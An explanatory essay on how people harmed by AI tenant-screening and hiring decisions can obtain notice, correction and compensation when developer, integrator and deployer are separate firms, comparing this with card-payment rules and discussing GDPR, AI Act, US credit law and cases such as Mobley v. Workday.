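# Redress for harmful AI decisions when the developer, integrator and deployer are separate firms

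## The firms behind an AI decision and the parties to a card payment

Landlords, employers and lenders use AI products to help them decide whom to accept, and some of those decisions are wrong. Redress means reversing a harmful decision, correcting the record behind it, paying compensation or preventing a repeat. Usually several companies share the work of building and using the software, and the person with the complaint may not know that most of them exist.

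The developer trains the AI model and supplies it to others. The integrator builds that model into a product for a particular use, such as screening tenants or sorting job applications. The deployer, such as a property manager, employer or bank, uses the product to make or guide decisions about people. One company can fill all three roles, but redress becomes harder when each role belongs to a separate company.

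Writers use these words differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the firm that uses the system a "deployer", but the paper itself calls the integrator the "deployer". Here, "deployer" has the Act's meaning.

### What each firm controls, sees and signs

| | Controls | Can see | Has a contract with |
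|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its updates and the terms of supply | Test results and known weaknesses of the model | The integrator |
| Integrator | Which records the product searches, how it matches them to a person, what the customer receives | The applicant's file and the model's output | The developer and the deployer |
| Deployer | The cut-off, any human review, the final decision | The application and the finished report | The integrator and, at most, the applicant |
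| Applicant | Her own application | The refusal | The deployer, at most |

Firms in this chain know less about the stages further from their own. A developer knows the ways its model tends to fail, as Reed and colleagues observe, but does not know how buyers will use it. The integrator adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, yet it is often smaller and technically weaker than the developer. The deployer understands its own use best but may not know about weaknesses the other firms have found. Sometimes commercial secrecy stops firms from sharing what they know. In other cases nobody has the information, because the risk comes from how two firms' components interact and appears only once the product is in use.

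*Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in large language models, describes how each organisation in a chain can add its own standing instructions to the model, and the organisations after it often won't know about them. For example, an integrator might instruct a model to treat every housing-court filing as a serious warning. The property manager who buys the product would see a low score but not the instruction.

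Deployers can also have limited control over the systems they use. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* describes CrimSAFE, a product that sorts applicants' criminal records into categories. The landlord may accept or reject its recommendation but has only a few filters to adjust, and one category combines vandalism with traffic accidents. A landlord who wants to exclude applicants with vandalism records must therefore also exclude those with traffic accident records, or override the product case by case. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes the broader point that the company dealing with the public may lack the access or the power to fix a fault. That company needs information from its suppliers and a way to refer the problem to the supplier best placed to solve it.

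Each firm contracts with the next one in the chain. The integrator accepts the developer's terms, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the few large model suppliers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. The integrator then sells to the deployer on its own terms. A rental applicant normally signs neither contract. She fills in the landlord's application form and consents to a screening report, which the landlord orders. The Maryland Attorney General (2023) told federal regulators that most landlords require such a report as an integral part of the application. If the landlord turns her down, there is no lease, and her only contract may be whatever she agreed to when she paid an application fee.

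Renters seem to experience tenant screening as a transaction with one party. For *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), the advocacy group TechEquity asked more than 1,000 California renters to name the company that had screened them. About 76% named their landlord or property manager, and 3% named a screening company.

Outsiders with more time would struggle too. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart links between about 9,700 organisations. Their coverage is densest around the large model developers, and public documents omit private deals, probably including the supply agreement between a small tenant-screening company and its model developer.

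### Ana's refused tenancy

Tenant screening is a small-scale example of the whole chain. Landlords used to receive an applicant's raw credit, criminal and eviction records and draw their own conclusions. According to TechEquity, they increasingly receive a score or recommendation without seeing the data behind it.

Ana is an invented applicant, and her figures are invented too. She applies for a flat through a property manager, who orders a report from a tenant-screening product. The integrator sells that product and built it on the developer's model. The report lists an eviction, and the property manager refuses her. The eviction was not hers. Ana rents a similar flat elsewhere for $250 a month more and stays for nine months. Her loss is:

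- $150 in fees
- 9 months × $250 = $2,250 in extra rent
- $2,400 in total

Any of the three firms may have gone wrong. The developer's model may have misread a court record, for instance by mistaking someone mentioned in the papers for the tenant who lost the case. The integrator may have merged two people's files because their names and dates of birth were close. The property manager may have set a cut-off so harsh that a single eviction meant refusal, and then skipped its own review of the report.

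These causes can combine. A harsh cut-off cannot have put a false eviction on Ana's file, so even if the property manager is at fault, something must also have gone wrong before the report reached them. The false entry alone need not have lost her the flat, because a manager who read the report and phoned her might have quickly cleared it up.

The case is an ordinary one. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) pooled the California results with new surveys in Georgia and North Carolina and found that 36.5% of landlords followed the screening recommendation without further review. The share was 38.91% among landlords with one to four units and 33.46% among the rest. Georgia and North Carolina contributed only 100 landlords each, and TechEquity urges caution, though the three states' results were within three percentage points of each other. In the same surveys, an applicant with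 an eviction record was 84% more likely to be turned down than one without, so a record that belongs to someone else can do an applicant serious harm.

Evidence on how often such entries are false is weaker. In the National Consumer Law Center's *New Report Examines How Abuse and Bias in Tenant Screening Harm Renters*, a high percentage of the attorneys, advocates and counsellors surveyed reported errors, and they said landlords ignored the disputes that followed. Renters consult these people when something has gone wrong, so their answers show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

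*AI + Tenant Screening*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes the closest real parallel, the case of Mary Louis. Louis had a recommendation from a landlord of 17 years, a housing voucher and a co-signer with a high credit score. SafeRent Solutions scored her too low, the landlord refused her, and she moved into a more expensive apartment. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the system failed to take account of vouchers, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. Louis complained about what the score left out, while Ana complains about a fact that was untrue. An untrue fact ought to be easier to prove, so Ana's case is fairly favourable to the person complaining.

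### Four kinds of redress

Money would not give Ana everything she needs. Hopkins and colleagues divide redress into four kinds, which they call recourse, repair, reparation and prevention.

Recourse stops the harm, and either the responsible party or the injured party can bring it about. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for the steps a person can take to reverse a prediction about them. For Ana, recourse means that the property manager withdraws the refusal, or at least stops relying on the report. It helps most in the first days, because if the manager withdraws the refusal before she signs the other lease, she avoids the $2,250 in extra rent.

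Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the person to her earlier position. The integrator removes the eviction from Ana's file, and the property manager reconsiders her application. One step can happen without the other. Ana could get the flat while the false entry stays in the integrator's database, where it would appear in the next report a landlord orders on her.

Reparation is compensation. In Ana's case it is the $2,400, paid by one of the firms or by several.

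Prevention comes too late for Ana's first refusal, but it protects her next application and those of other people whose files have the same fault. The measures needed depend on the cause. The developer might have to correct how its model reads court filings, the integrator might need a stricter rule for matching names, and the property manager might need a person to review the report before refusing an applicant.

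Hopkins and colleagues add that redress happens only if it is achievable and if the necessary parties agree to it or come under enough pressure to accept it. The distinction is useful because Ana's remedies fail for different reasons. Once the property manager has let the flat to someone else, full repair is impossible, however willing everyone is. Paying her $2,400 is achievable, but no firm agrees that it should be the one to pay. The property manager can provide recourse on its own. Lasting repair needs the integrator, and prevention needs whichever firm made the mistake, though at the outset nobody knows which firm that is.

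### The problem of many hands

Scholars of computing call this last difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people and organisations contribute to a system, no single one of them may have caused a failure. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes the explanation that "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most visible causes of the mishap are not where people made the decisions. The visible cause of Ana's refusal is a property manager's letter, but the decision that mattered may have been an engineer's choice, two years earlier, about how closely two dates of birth must match.

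Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment. A downstream firm blames a change in the model, and the model's supplier blames the way that firm integrated it. Few firms keep records that would trace a fault across company boundaries, so neither claim is easy to refute. The injured person goes from one support desk to the next. In Ana's case, the property manager might truthfully answer that it relied on a specialist's report, the integrator that it only made a recommendation and its customer took the decision, and the developer that it supplied a general-purpose model and never heard of Ana.

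The firms may also genuinely not know where a fault came from. Hopkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one company's speech-to-text model transcribes doctors' notes and another company's model uses the records to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it less accurate for certain medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis warnings get worse in some hospitals, and several of them drop the product. The company that sells the sepsis model may not know that the transcription company exists.

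On their analysis, having a single firm in all three roles would only partly solve this. A firm that owns the whole chain can find and fix a fault more easily because it can see every component. But it has little incentive to admit fault, and it can still blame how the customer used the product. Among separate firms in a competitive market, a claim for compensation is relatively straightforward once everyone knows who was involved and what each did, but Ana cannot establish this.

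Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible, but they think that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They propose allocating responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. This is persuasive as an account of fairness between companies, but it is awkward for Ana, because someone must investigate all four factors before anyone knows what each firm owes. A system can decide whom she can turn to without waiting for the firms to divide responsibility among themselves, as card payments already do.

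### The parties to a card payment

When Ana buys a $100 lamp with a credit card, she is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The bank that gave her the card is the issuer. The shop's bank, the acquirer, receives card payments for the shop. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks.

The shop's card reader sends the details of the purchase to the acquirer, often through a separate processing company. The acquirer passes them over the network to the issuer, which approves the payment. The money then moves from the issuer to the acquirer and on to the shop, and the issuer bills Ana for $100. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) puts the merchant's fee at roughly 1% to 3% of the payment, so the shop keeps about $97 to $99. The companies in the chain split the fee. This is called the "four-party" model, after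 the two customers (Ana and the shop) and their two banks; the network isn't counted. American Express and Discover run three-party systems, in which the network is both issuer and acquirer.

Ana has a contract with her issuer, and the shop has one with its acquirer. But Ana has no contract with the acquirer, the shop has none with the issuer, and the two banks may never have dealt with each other before. A refused tenancy has similar gaps, but a card payment has common rules. The rules Visa (2024) publishes bind its member banks directly. They require every acquirer to have an agreement with each of its merchants that obliges the merchant to follow Visa's rules on accepting cards, managing risk and processing payments, and that reserves Visa's right to limit or terminate the arrangement. A corner shop that has never signed anything with Visa is therefore subject to Visa's rules, and it could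 lose the ability to take card payments if it breaks them. The rules also determine how a disputed payment is passed back along the chain, in a procedure called chargeback, and who bears the loss.

Visa's rules expressly give third parties no rights, so a cardholder like Ana could not sue on them. Her protection comes from legislation and through the bank that issued her card, which is where Visa refers cardholders with a question about a transaction. Still, she knows where to go, and she is already that bank's customer.

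No firm in the tenancy chain does what a card issuer does. The property manager corresponds roughly to the merchant, since Ana deals with it directly. The two suppliers behind it, the developer and the integrator, owe her nothing by contract. The three firms have no shared rulebook, only one agreement between developer and integrator and another between integrator and property manager. A card payment also has a fixed amount and leaves a standard record with both banks, whereas Ana has to work out and prove her $2,400 figure.

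The developer is the closest equivalent to a card network in her case, because many integrators depend on its model and have to accept its terms. Hopkins and colleagues describe developers using that bargaining power to pass responsibility down the chain. Visa uses the same kind of power to pass down obligations, and a developer could similarly write a duty to handle complaints into its terms of supply.

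## Finding out that a decision was made and which firms shaped it

If the lamp shop charges Ana twice, she can see it on her card statement. The statement lists each purchase with its amount, date and merchant, and US federal rules also require it to include an address for reporting billing errors. It doesn't name the acquirer, but Ana doesn't need that name because her issuer can trace the payment from its own records.

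She receives nothing so routine after being refused the tenancy. The property manager may send her a single sentence saying it cannot offer her the flat. She would not learn from it that software had scored her, that the score was based on an eviction record, or that a company she had never dealt with had supplied the record.

The date on which she finds out matters too, because she can avoid the extra rent only until she signs the other lease.

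### What a usable notice contains

A notice that Ana could act on would tell her five things:

- the use of AI: a screening product scored her application
- the main reason: the report lists an eviction, and the property manager refuses applicants who have one
- the data: the court, date and case number of that eviction
- the firms: the property manager, the integrator and the developer
- where to complain: someone with the power to change the decision, and a regulator if that fails

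*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws on an earlier model of how people challenge AI decisions, in which the person must also learn that they can challenge the decision. Ana might not think she can, since landlords are largely free to choose their tenants.

People told about an AI decision should first be given the reason for it. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each read an invented letter from a city government accusing them of illegal holiday letting, then an information sheet about the AI system behind the accusation. The sheet listed the factors that had raised their risk score, with weights such as +3.87 for the street code. One participant objected, "Don't give me these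 numbers." Every participant wanted to know first why the system had flagged them, which the weights did not explain.

Beyond the reason, people wanted different things. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted the weights and details of the model's development so that they could challenge them. Some participants also began to question the system itself when they imagined that they had never let their home, because it would be hard to prove that something had not happened. Ana is in a similar position, and the case number would help her more than any account of the model, because she can use it to look up the court record and show that the evicted tenant was someone else.

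All 21 participants had university degrees and were reacting to an imagined accusation by a public authority, so tenants may behave differently. A few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside an interview, which is a reason to keep the notice short and provide the details on request.

### Notice rights in the United States

No single law gives Ana all five items. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refusals of credit, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers refusals that rely on a consumer report, which can include a tenant-screening report. In the EU, the main sources are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 86 of the AI Act.

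| | US refusal of credit | US refusal using a consumer report | GDPR Article 15, automated decision | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the person gets it | With the refusal, or on request | With the refusal | On request | On request |
| Use of AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main reasons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data relied on | Only what the reasons reveal | Yes, from the reporting agency | Yes | Only the main elements |
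| Firms involved | The lender | The reporting agency | Sources and recipients of the data | No duty to name suppliers |
| Where to complain | A federal regulator | The reporting agency | The data protection authority | No |

The duty on lenders is the stricter of the two American rules. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told a congressional committee that a lender's reasons must be specific and must reflect the factors it actually considered or scored. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance saying that lenders using AI had the same duty, even if their model was too opaque to explain. The Bureau has since rescinded both documents as part of a mass withdrawal of guidance. The Center argues that the duty still stands, which seems right, because the statute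 and the regulation themselves impose it.

A landlord has to tell Ana less. The statute requires the notice to give the name, address and telephone number of the agency that produced the report, and to state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The notice must also tell her that she can have a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days. Ana would therefore have the name of the integrator, which cannot explain the refusal, but no right to an explanation from the property manager, which could give one. Her file would still help, because she would see an eviction that isn't hers, guess that it led to the refusal and dispute the entry.

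Even this applies only if the landlord used a consumer report. A landlord who pastes an application into a general-purpose chatbot and follows its advice would owe no notice under this Act if no reporting agency supplied a report.

Compliance also appears to be poor. The Federal Reserve, which examines certain state banks, listed failures to give these notices among the most common consumer violations of 2022, and consumer advocates told the Center that landlords often omit them. Many courts have held that a 2003 amendment stopped individuals from suing over a missing notice. In those courts, only a regulator can take action against a landlord who sends Ana no notice.

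### Access and explanation under the GDPR

If Ana lived in the EU, she could ask both the property manager and the integrator for the personal data they hold on her. Article 15 of the GDPR would also entitle her to know who has received the data and to any available information about where it came from. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a person can normally insist on the recipients' names, so a request to the integrator could reveal every landlord who had received the false eviction record. The integrator would have a month to reply, or up to three if the request were complex, and Ana may well have signed the other lease by then.

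If the decision was fully automated and had legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15 also gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, she can still demand human involvement and contest the result.

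Separate firms could once easily avoid these rules because the scoring company could say its customer made the decision, and the customer could say it did not know how the score worked. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that its customers made the decisions.

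The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with the person. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would owe an explanation it could not give, while the scoring company would have the information but no duty to provide it.

The ruling would help Ana if her property manager simply followed the screening recommendation, as many of the landlords TechEquity surveyed did. The integrator would then count as having made the decision and would owe her the explanation. Her position would be weaker if the manager had weighed the score against references and a phone call, and she has no way of knowing which happened. The ruling probably does not apply to the developer, at least if the developer only processes data on the integrator's instructions, because these duties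 fall on the firm that determines why and how the data are used.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the scoring firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula does not meet that standard, but an account of how different data would have changed the result may. For Ana, it could be enough to say that without the eviction entry, her score would have been above the property manager's cut-off.

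The firm cannot refuse the request simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the contested information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a general rule, refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. These rules protect the right of access, but a dispute over secrecy could take far longer than the person's search for a flat.

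These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that when the AI Act amendment became law in July 2026, proposed GDPR amendments from the same legislative package were still under negotiation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

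The list, in Annex III of the Act, includes software for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, but it does not mention private lettings. Ana's screening report might qualify if its score measures her ability to pay. A report that only searches eviction records would be less likely to qualify. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. The final version could make it clearer which reports qualify.

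The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally already applies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and none of the listed exceptions covers Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

But for uses on the Annex III list, the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on 2 December 2027, as does the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market before that date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, these provisions give a refused applicant little to rely on before December 2027, and perhaps nothing after that if the product stays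 the same. A court could interpret Article 86 more generously, but someone advising Ana today would do better to start with the GDPR.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence on what happens after a legislature requires notice. Since July 2023, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races or gives them high scores.

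For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only three notices mentioned the types of data involved. The students did not submit applications, so the search was a fair test of what someone could learn before applying, but it missed any notices that employers send directly to applicants. The true number of notices is probably higher.

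The low counts do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output decisive weight, for instance by ranking it above every other criterion. Employers judge for themselves whether they do this, and of 26 that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance". The law places duties on employers, not on the vendors that supply most of the tools.

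Over 18 months, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, though the law does not cover all such software. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not identify when the employer first used the tool, even though the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not identify the type of job. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

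Even a perfect audit of selection rates would not have helped someone like Ana, because a tool can select men and women at equal rates and still mistake one person for another with a similar name.

The city relies on complaints to enforce the law, but a rejected applicant can complain about a tool only if she knows about it. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most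 of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints.

American credit law largely avoids this problem because lenders must give or offer reasons to every borrower they refuse, whatever software they used. A refused borrower who receives neither can therefore recognise a violation. A rule for tenancies could work in the same way, requiring landlords to send every refused applicant a notice that includes whether AI was used.

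### Naming one firm or the whole chain

A rule-maker then has to decide which firms the notice should name. The simplest design names only the deployer, which gives Ana one place to go. Most renters already think the landlord screened them. One of Yurrita and colleagues' participants argued that a citizen does not know the city hall outsourced its system, so the city hall should answer to her and leave the contractor to fix the fault. Naming all three firms might also send Ana to the developer, which has never heard of her. Card statements similarly leave out firms that the cardholder never needs to contact.

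The comparison with cards is imperfect, though, because a card issuer can trace a payment and send a dispute back along the chain, while a property manager cannot correct the integrator's file. Ana can ask for the correction herself only if she learns the integrator's name.

Naming the whole chain would also let people find out that they share a problem. Twenty renters refused by twenty landlords have no reason to contact one another unless their notices name the same product. Several interview participants thought that people could realistically challenge the system itself, rather than their own result, only as a group.

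Which regulator is responsible can also depend on which firms built the system. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises providers of systems whose model and product come from the same company or group. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including products like the one in Ana's case, where the developer and integrator are separate. Ana's notice named only the property manager, so she could not tell from it which office was responsible.

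The main practical objection is that the property manager may not know who the developer is. The integrator does know, and its contract could require it to pass on the developer's name and the version of the model in use on the day of the decision. This information is hard to recover later if nobody records it at the time. Public documents omit private supply deals, and Gerchick and colleagues struggled to tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

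Ana doesn't need all of this on the first page. The best design is probably a short notice that names the property manager as the place to complain and the integrator as the holder of the file. A reference number would let the firms and the regulator look up the developer and the model version. Card payments already work this way, with a reference number on each transaction from which the issuer can identify the acquirer. Ana's notice might read:

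> We refused your application because a screening report lists an eviction against you. The integrator's software produced the report using AI. The court and case number are below. If the record is wrong, you can call us today and we will look again. You can also ask the integrator to correct your file, quoting this reference number.

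## Which firm must answer the person harmed

Ana's notice gives her the property manager's phone number. If the manager reconsiders and offers her the flat, she may need nothing more. If someone else has already moved in, she needs a firm that owes her the $2,400. That firm may be able to recover the money from whichever firm made the mistake.

### Three rules applied to Ana's refusal

A rule-maker could make the deployer answer for every firm behind it, let Ana claim from any firm in the chain, or give her a claim only against the firm at fault. Suppose the integrator caused the refusal by merging Ana's file with an evicted tenant's, and suppose a firm that has closed has no money left. Ana would receive:

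| | All three firms can pay | The property manager has closed | The integrator has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer answers | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Ana chooses any firm | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Only the firm at fault answers | $2,400 if she picks the integrator, otherwise $0 | $2,400 if she picks the integrator, otherwise $0 | $0 |

A rule that makes the deployer answer is the easiest for Ana to use. She already knows the property manager, and it cannot send her away by blaming the integrator. The manager pays her and then seeks repayment from the integrator. The rule is harsh on small deployers, though. A landlord with two flats could owe $2,400 for a mistake in a database they have never seen.

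Letting Ana choose which firm to claim from protects her best, because she is paid as long as one firm in the chain is solvent. She still collects only $2,400 in total. The objection is that people would claim from the firm with the most money, which will often be the developer. A developer that faced claims over thousands of refusals it knew nothing about might raise its prices or forbid tenant screening in its terms of supply.

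Requiring only the firm at fault to answer to the person harmed is the fairest rule between the firms. It also puts the cost on the firm that could have prevented the mistake, but only if the injured person can identify that firm. If all three firms seemed to Ana equally likely to be at fault and she could afford to pursue only one, her claim would be worth a third of $2,400, or $800, before costs.

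Ana's position in the United States today is closest to this last rule. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell reports on people to follow reasonable procedures to make those reports as accurate as possible, and people can sue over careless or wilful breaches. Ana could therefore claim from the integrator if it matched names carelessly. She probably has no claim against the property manager for relying on the report, since the Act mainly requires landlords to give notice. The developer probably falls outside the Act if it only supplies a model. If the model misread a court record and the integrator had taken reasonable care, Ana might have nobody to claim from.

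### Lenders that answer for sellers

Consumer credit once had a similar gap. A shop would sell furniture on instalments and then sell the customer's loan contract to a finance company. If the furniture fell apart, the shop had already been paid, and the customer often still had to pay the finance company, which could ignore the shop's failings if it had bought the contract in good faith.

The US Federal Trade Commission closed much of this gap in 1975 with the Holder Rule. The rule requires sellers to include a notice in their consumer credit contracts that lets customers raise the claims and defences they have against the seller against any later holder of the contract. It also covers loans from lenders that work with the seller, such as those to which the seller refers customers.

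Suppose Ana borrows $5,000 through a car dealer that lied about the car, and she has repaid $1,500. If her claim against the dealer is large enough, she can refuse to pay the remaining $3,500 and recover up to $1,500 from the finance company. She cannot recover more than she has repaid, even if she also spent $2,000 on towing and hire cars.

The finance company may have done nothing wrong. The Commission reasoned that the company deals with the same sellers again and again, so it can refuse business from dishonest ones and make sellers take back bad loans, which someone buying one car cannot do.

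Under section 75 of the UK Consumer Credit Act 1974, if a seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling, the customer has the same claim against the lender, including a credit card issuer. The item's cash price must be more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The lender is liable for the whole loss even if the customer paid only the deposit by card. Unless the lender and seller have agreed otherwise, the lender can recover from the seller what it paid and its reasonable costs of defending the claim, but it bears the loss if the seller has gone bankrupt.

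Card issuers objected that they often had no direct dealings with the merchant, because a separate acquirer had signed it up. In *Office of Fair Trading v Lloyds TSB*, the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that section 75 still applied, and in 2007 the House of Lords confirmed that it covered purchases abroad. An issuer can therefore owe a customer money because of a foreign shop it has never dealt with. A developer could similarly object that it had no direct dealings with Ana.

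The American rule for credit cards is narrower. Under section 1026.12(c) of Regulation Z, a cardholder who has tried in good faith to settle a dispute with the merchant can raise it against the issuer and withhold payment. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, though these limits do not apply if, for example, the issuer controls the merchant. She can withhold only what she still owes on that purchase, so the rule does not help a customer who has already paid her bill. It also excludes tort claims, which are for wrongs, such as carelessness, that do not depend on a contract.

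These differences would matter a great deal to Ana. Suppose a rule-maker made the property manager answer for the integrator, using only the limit on recovery from each of these laws. Ana has already paid her $150 in fees.

| Limit copied from | Most the customer can recover | Ana would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Holder Rule | What she has paid under the contract | $150 |
| Section 75 | Her whole loss | $2,400 |
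| Regulation Z, 1026.12(c) | What she still owes on the purchase | $0 |

Most of Ana's loss is the extra rent she paid to a different landlord. Limits based on the purchase price work fairly well for a faulty sofa, but they exclude most of the harm from a wrong decision about a person.

The lending rules also leave the seller liable, so the customer can claim from either the seller or the lender. The lender usually has money and many customers over whom to spread its losses. A large property manager is like a lender in these respects, but a landlord with two flats is not. The integrator may be a better match for the lender, since it chooses its developer and can spread the cost of errors across every report it sells.

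### An airline answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known case against a deployer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel.

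Air Canada refused the reduction and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

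The tribunal did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, and Ana would benefit if she didn't have to either. Her claim is harder, however, because Moffatt was a customer who relied on information on the airline's own website. Ana did not rely on anything the property manager told her, and the false statement was one about her that the integrator sent to the manager. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. *Moffatt* is useful against a deployer that blames its software, but it is a weaker basis for making a deployer pay for a supplier's false data.

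### Mobley v. Workday and the agent theory

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software supplier Workday rather than any of the employers that had rejected him. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications, so it is roughly in the integrator's position. Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been turned down for all of them.

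Federal laws against discrimination at work apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not going to employ him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained how the laws could still apply in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Rita Lin's reasoning had five steps:

1. The laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
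2. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that an outside firm becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a traditional employer's function. One of them held a benefits administrator liable for using life-expectancy tables that gave men higher retirement payments.
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional employers' functions.
4. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had handed these functions to Workday. Its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.
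5. It makes no difference that software does the work, because the laws do not distinguish between an automated agent and a human one.

Workday could therefore be liable as an employer for its own conduct. The judge explained that a spreadsheet's maker could not be liable in this way if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, because the maker would have taken no part in the decision.

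The judge ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency", because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. The claims of disparate impact remained, which concern practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the motive. The order did not find that Workday's software had discriminated against anyone, because at this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

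### Workday's replies

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do but does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 appeals court decision that individual supervisors could not be sued as agents. Judge Lin held that this argument came too late and was wrong in any case. *Miller* protected individual employees with limited resources, whose employers already had good reason to control them. Workday was not an individual employee and, on the facts alleged, was not under its customers' tight control.

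The judge tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. The judge concluded that without the agent theory, nobody would be liable.

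Workday also says that it doesn't make the decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The question of control is a legal difficulty for Mobley. An agent normally acts under the control of the firm that appoints it, and it isn't clear that employers control Workday's work when they can't inspect its scoring rules.

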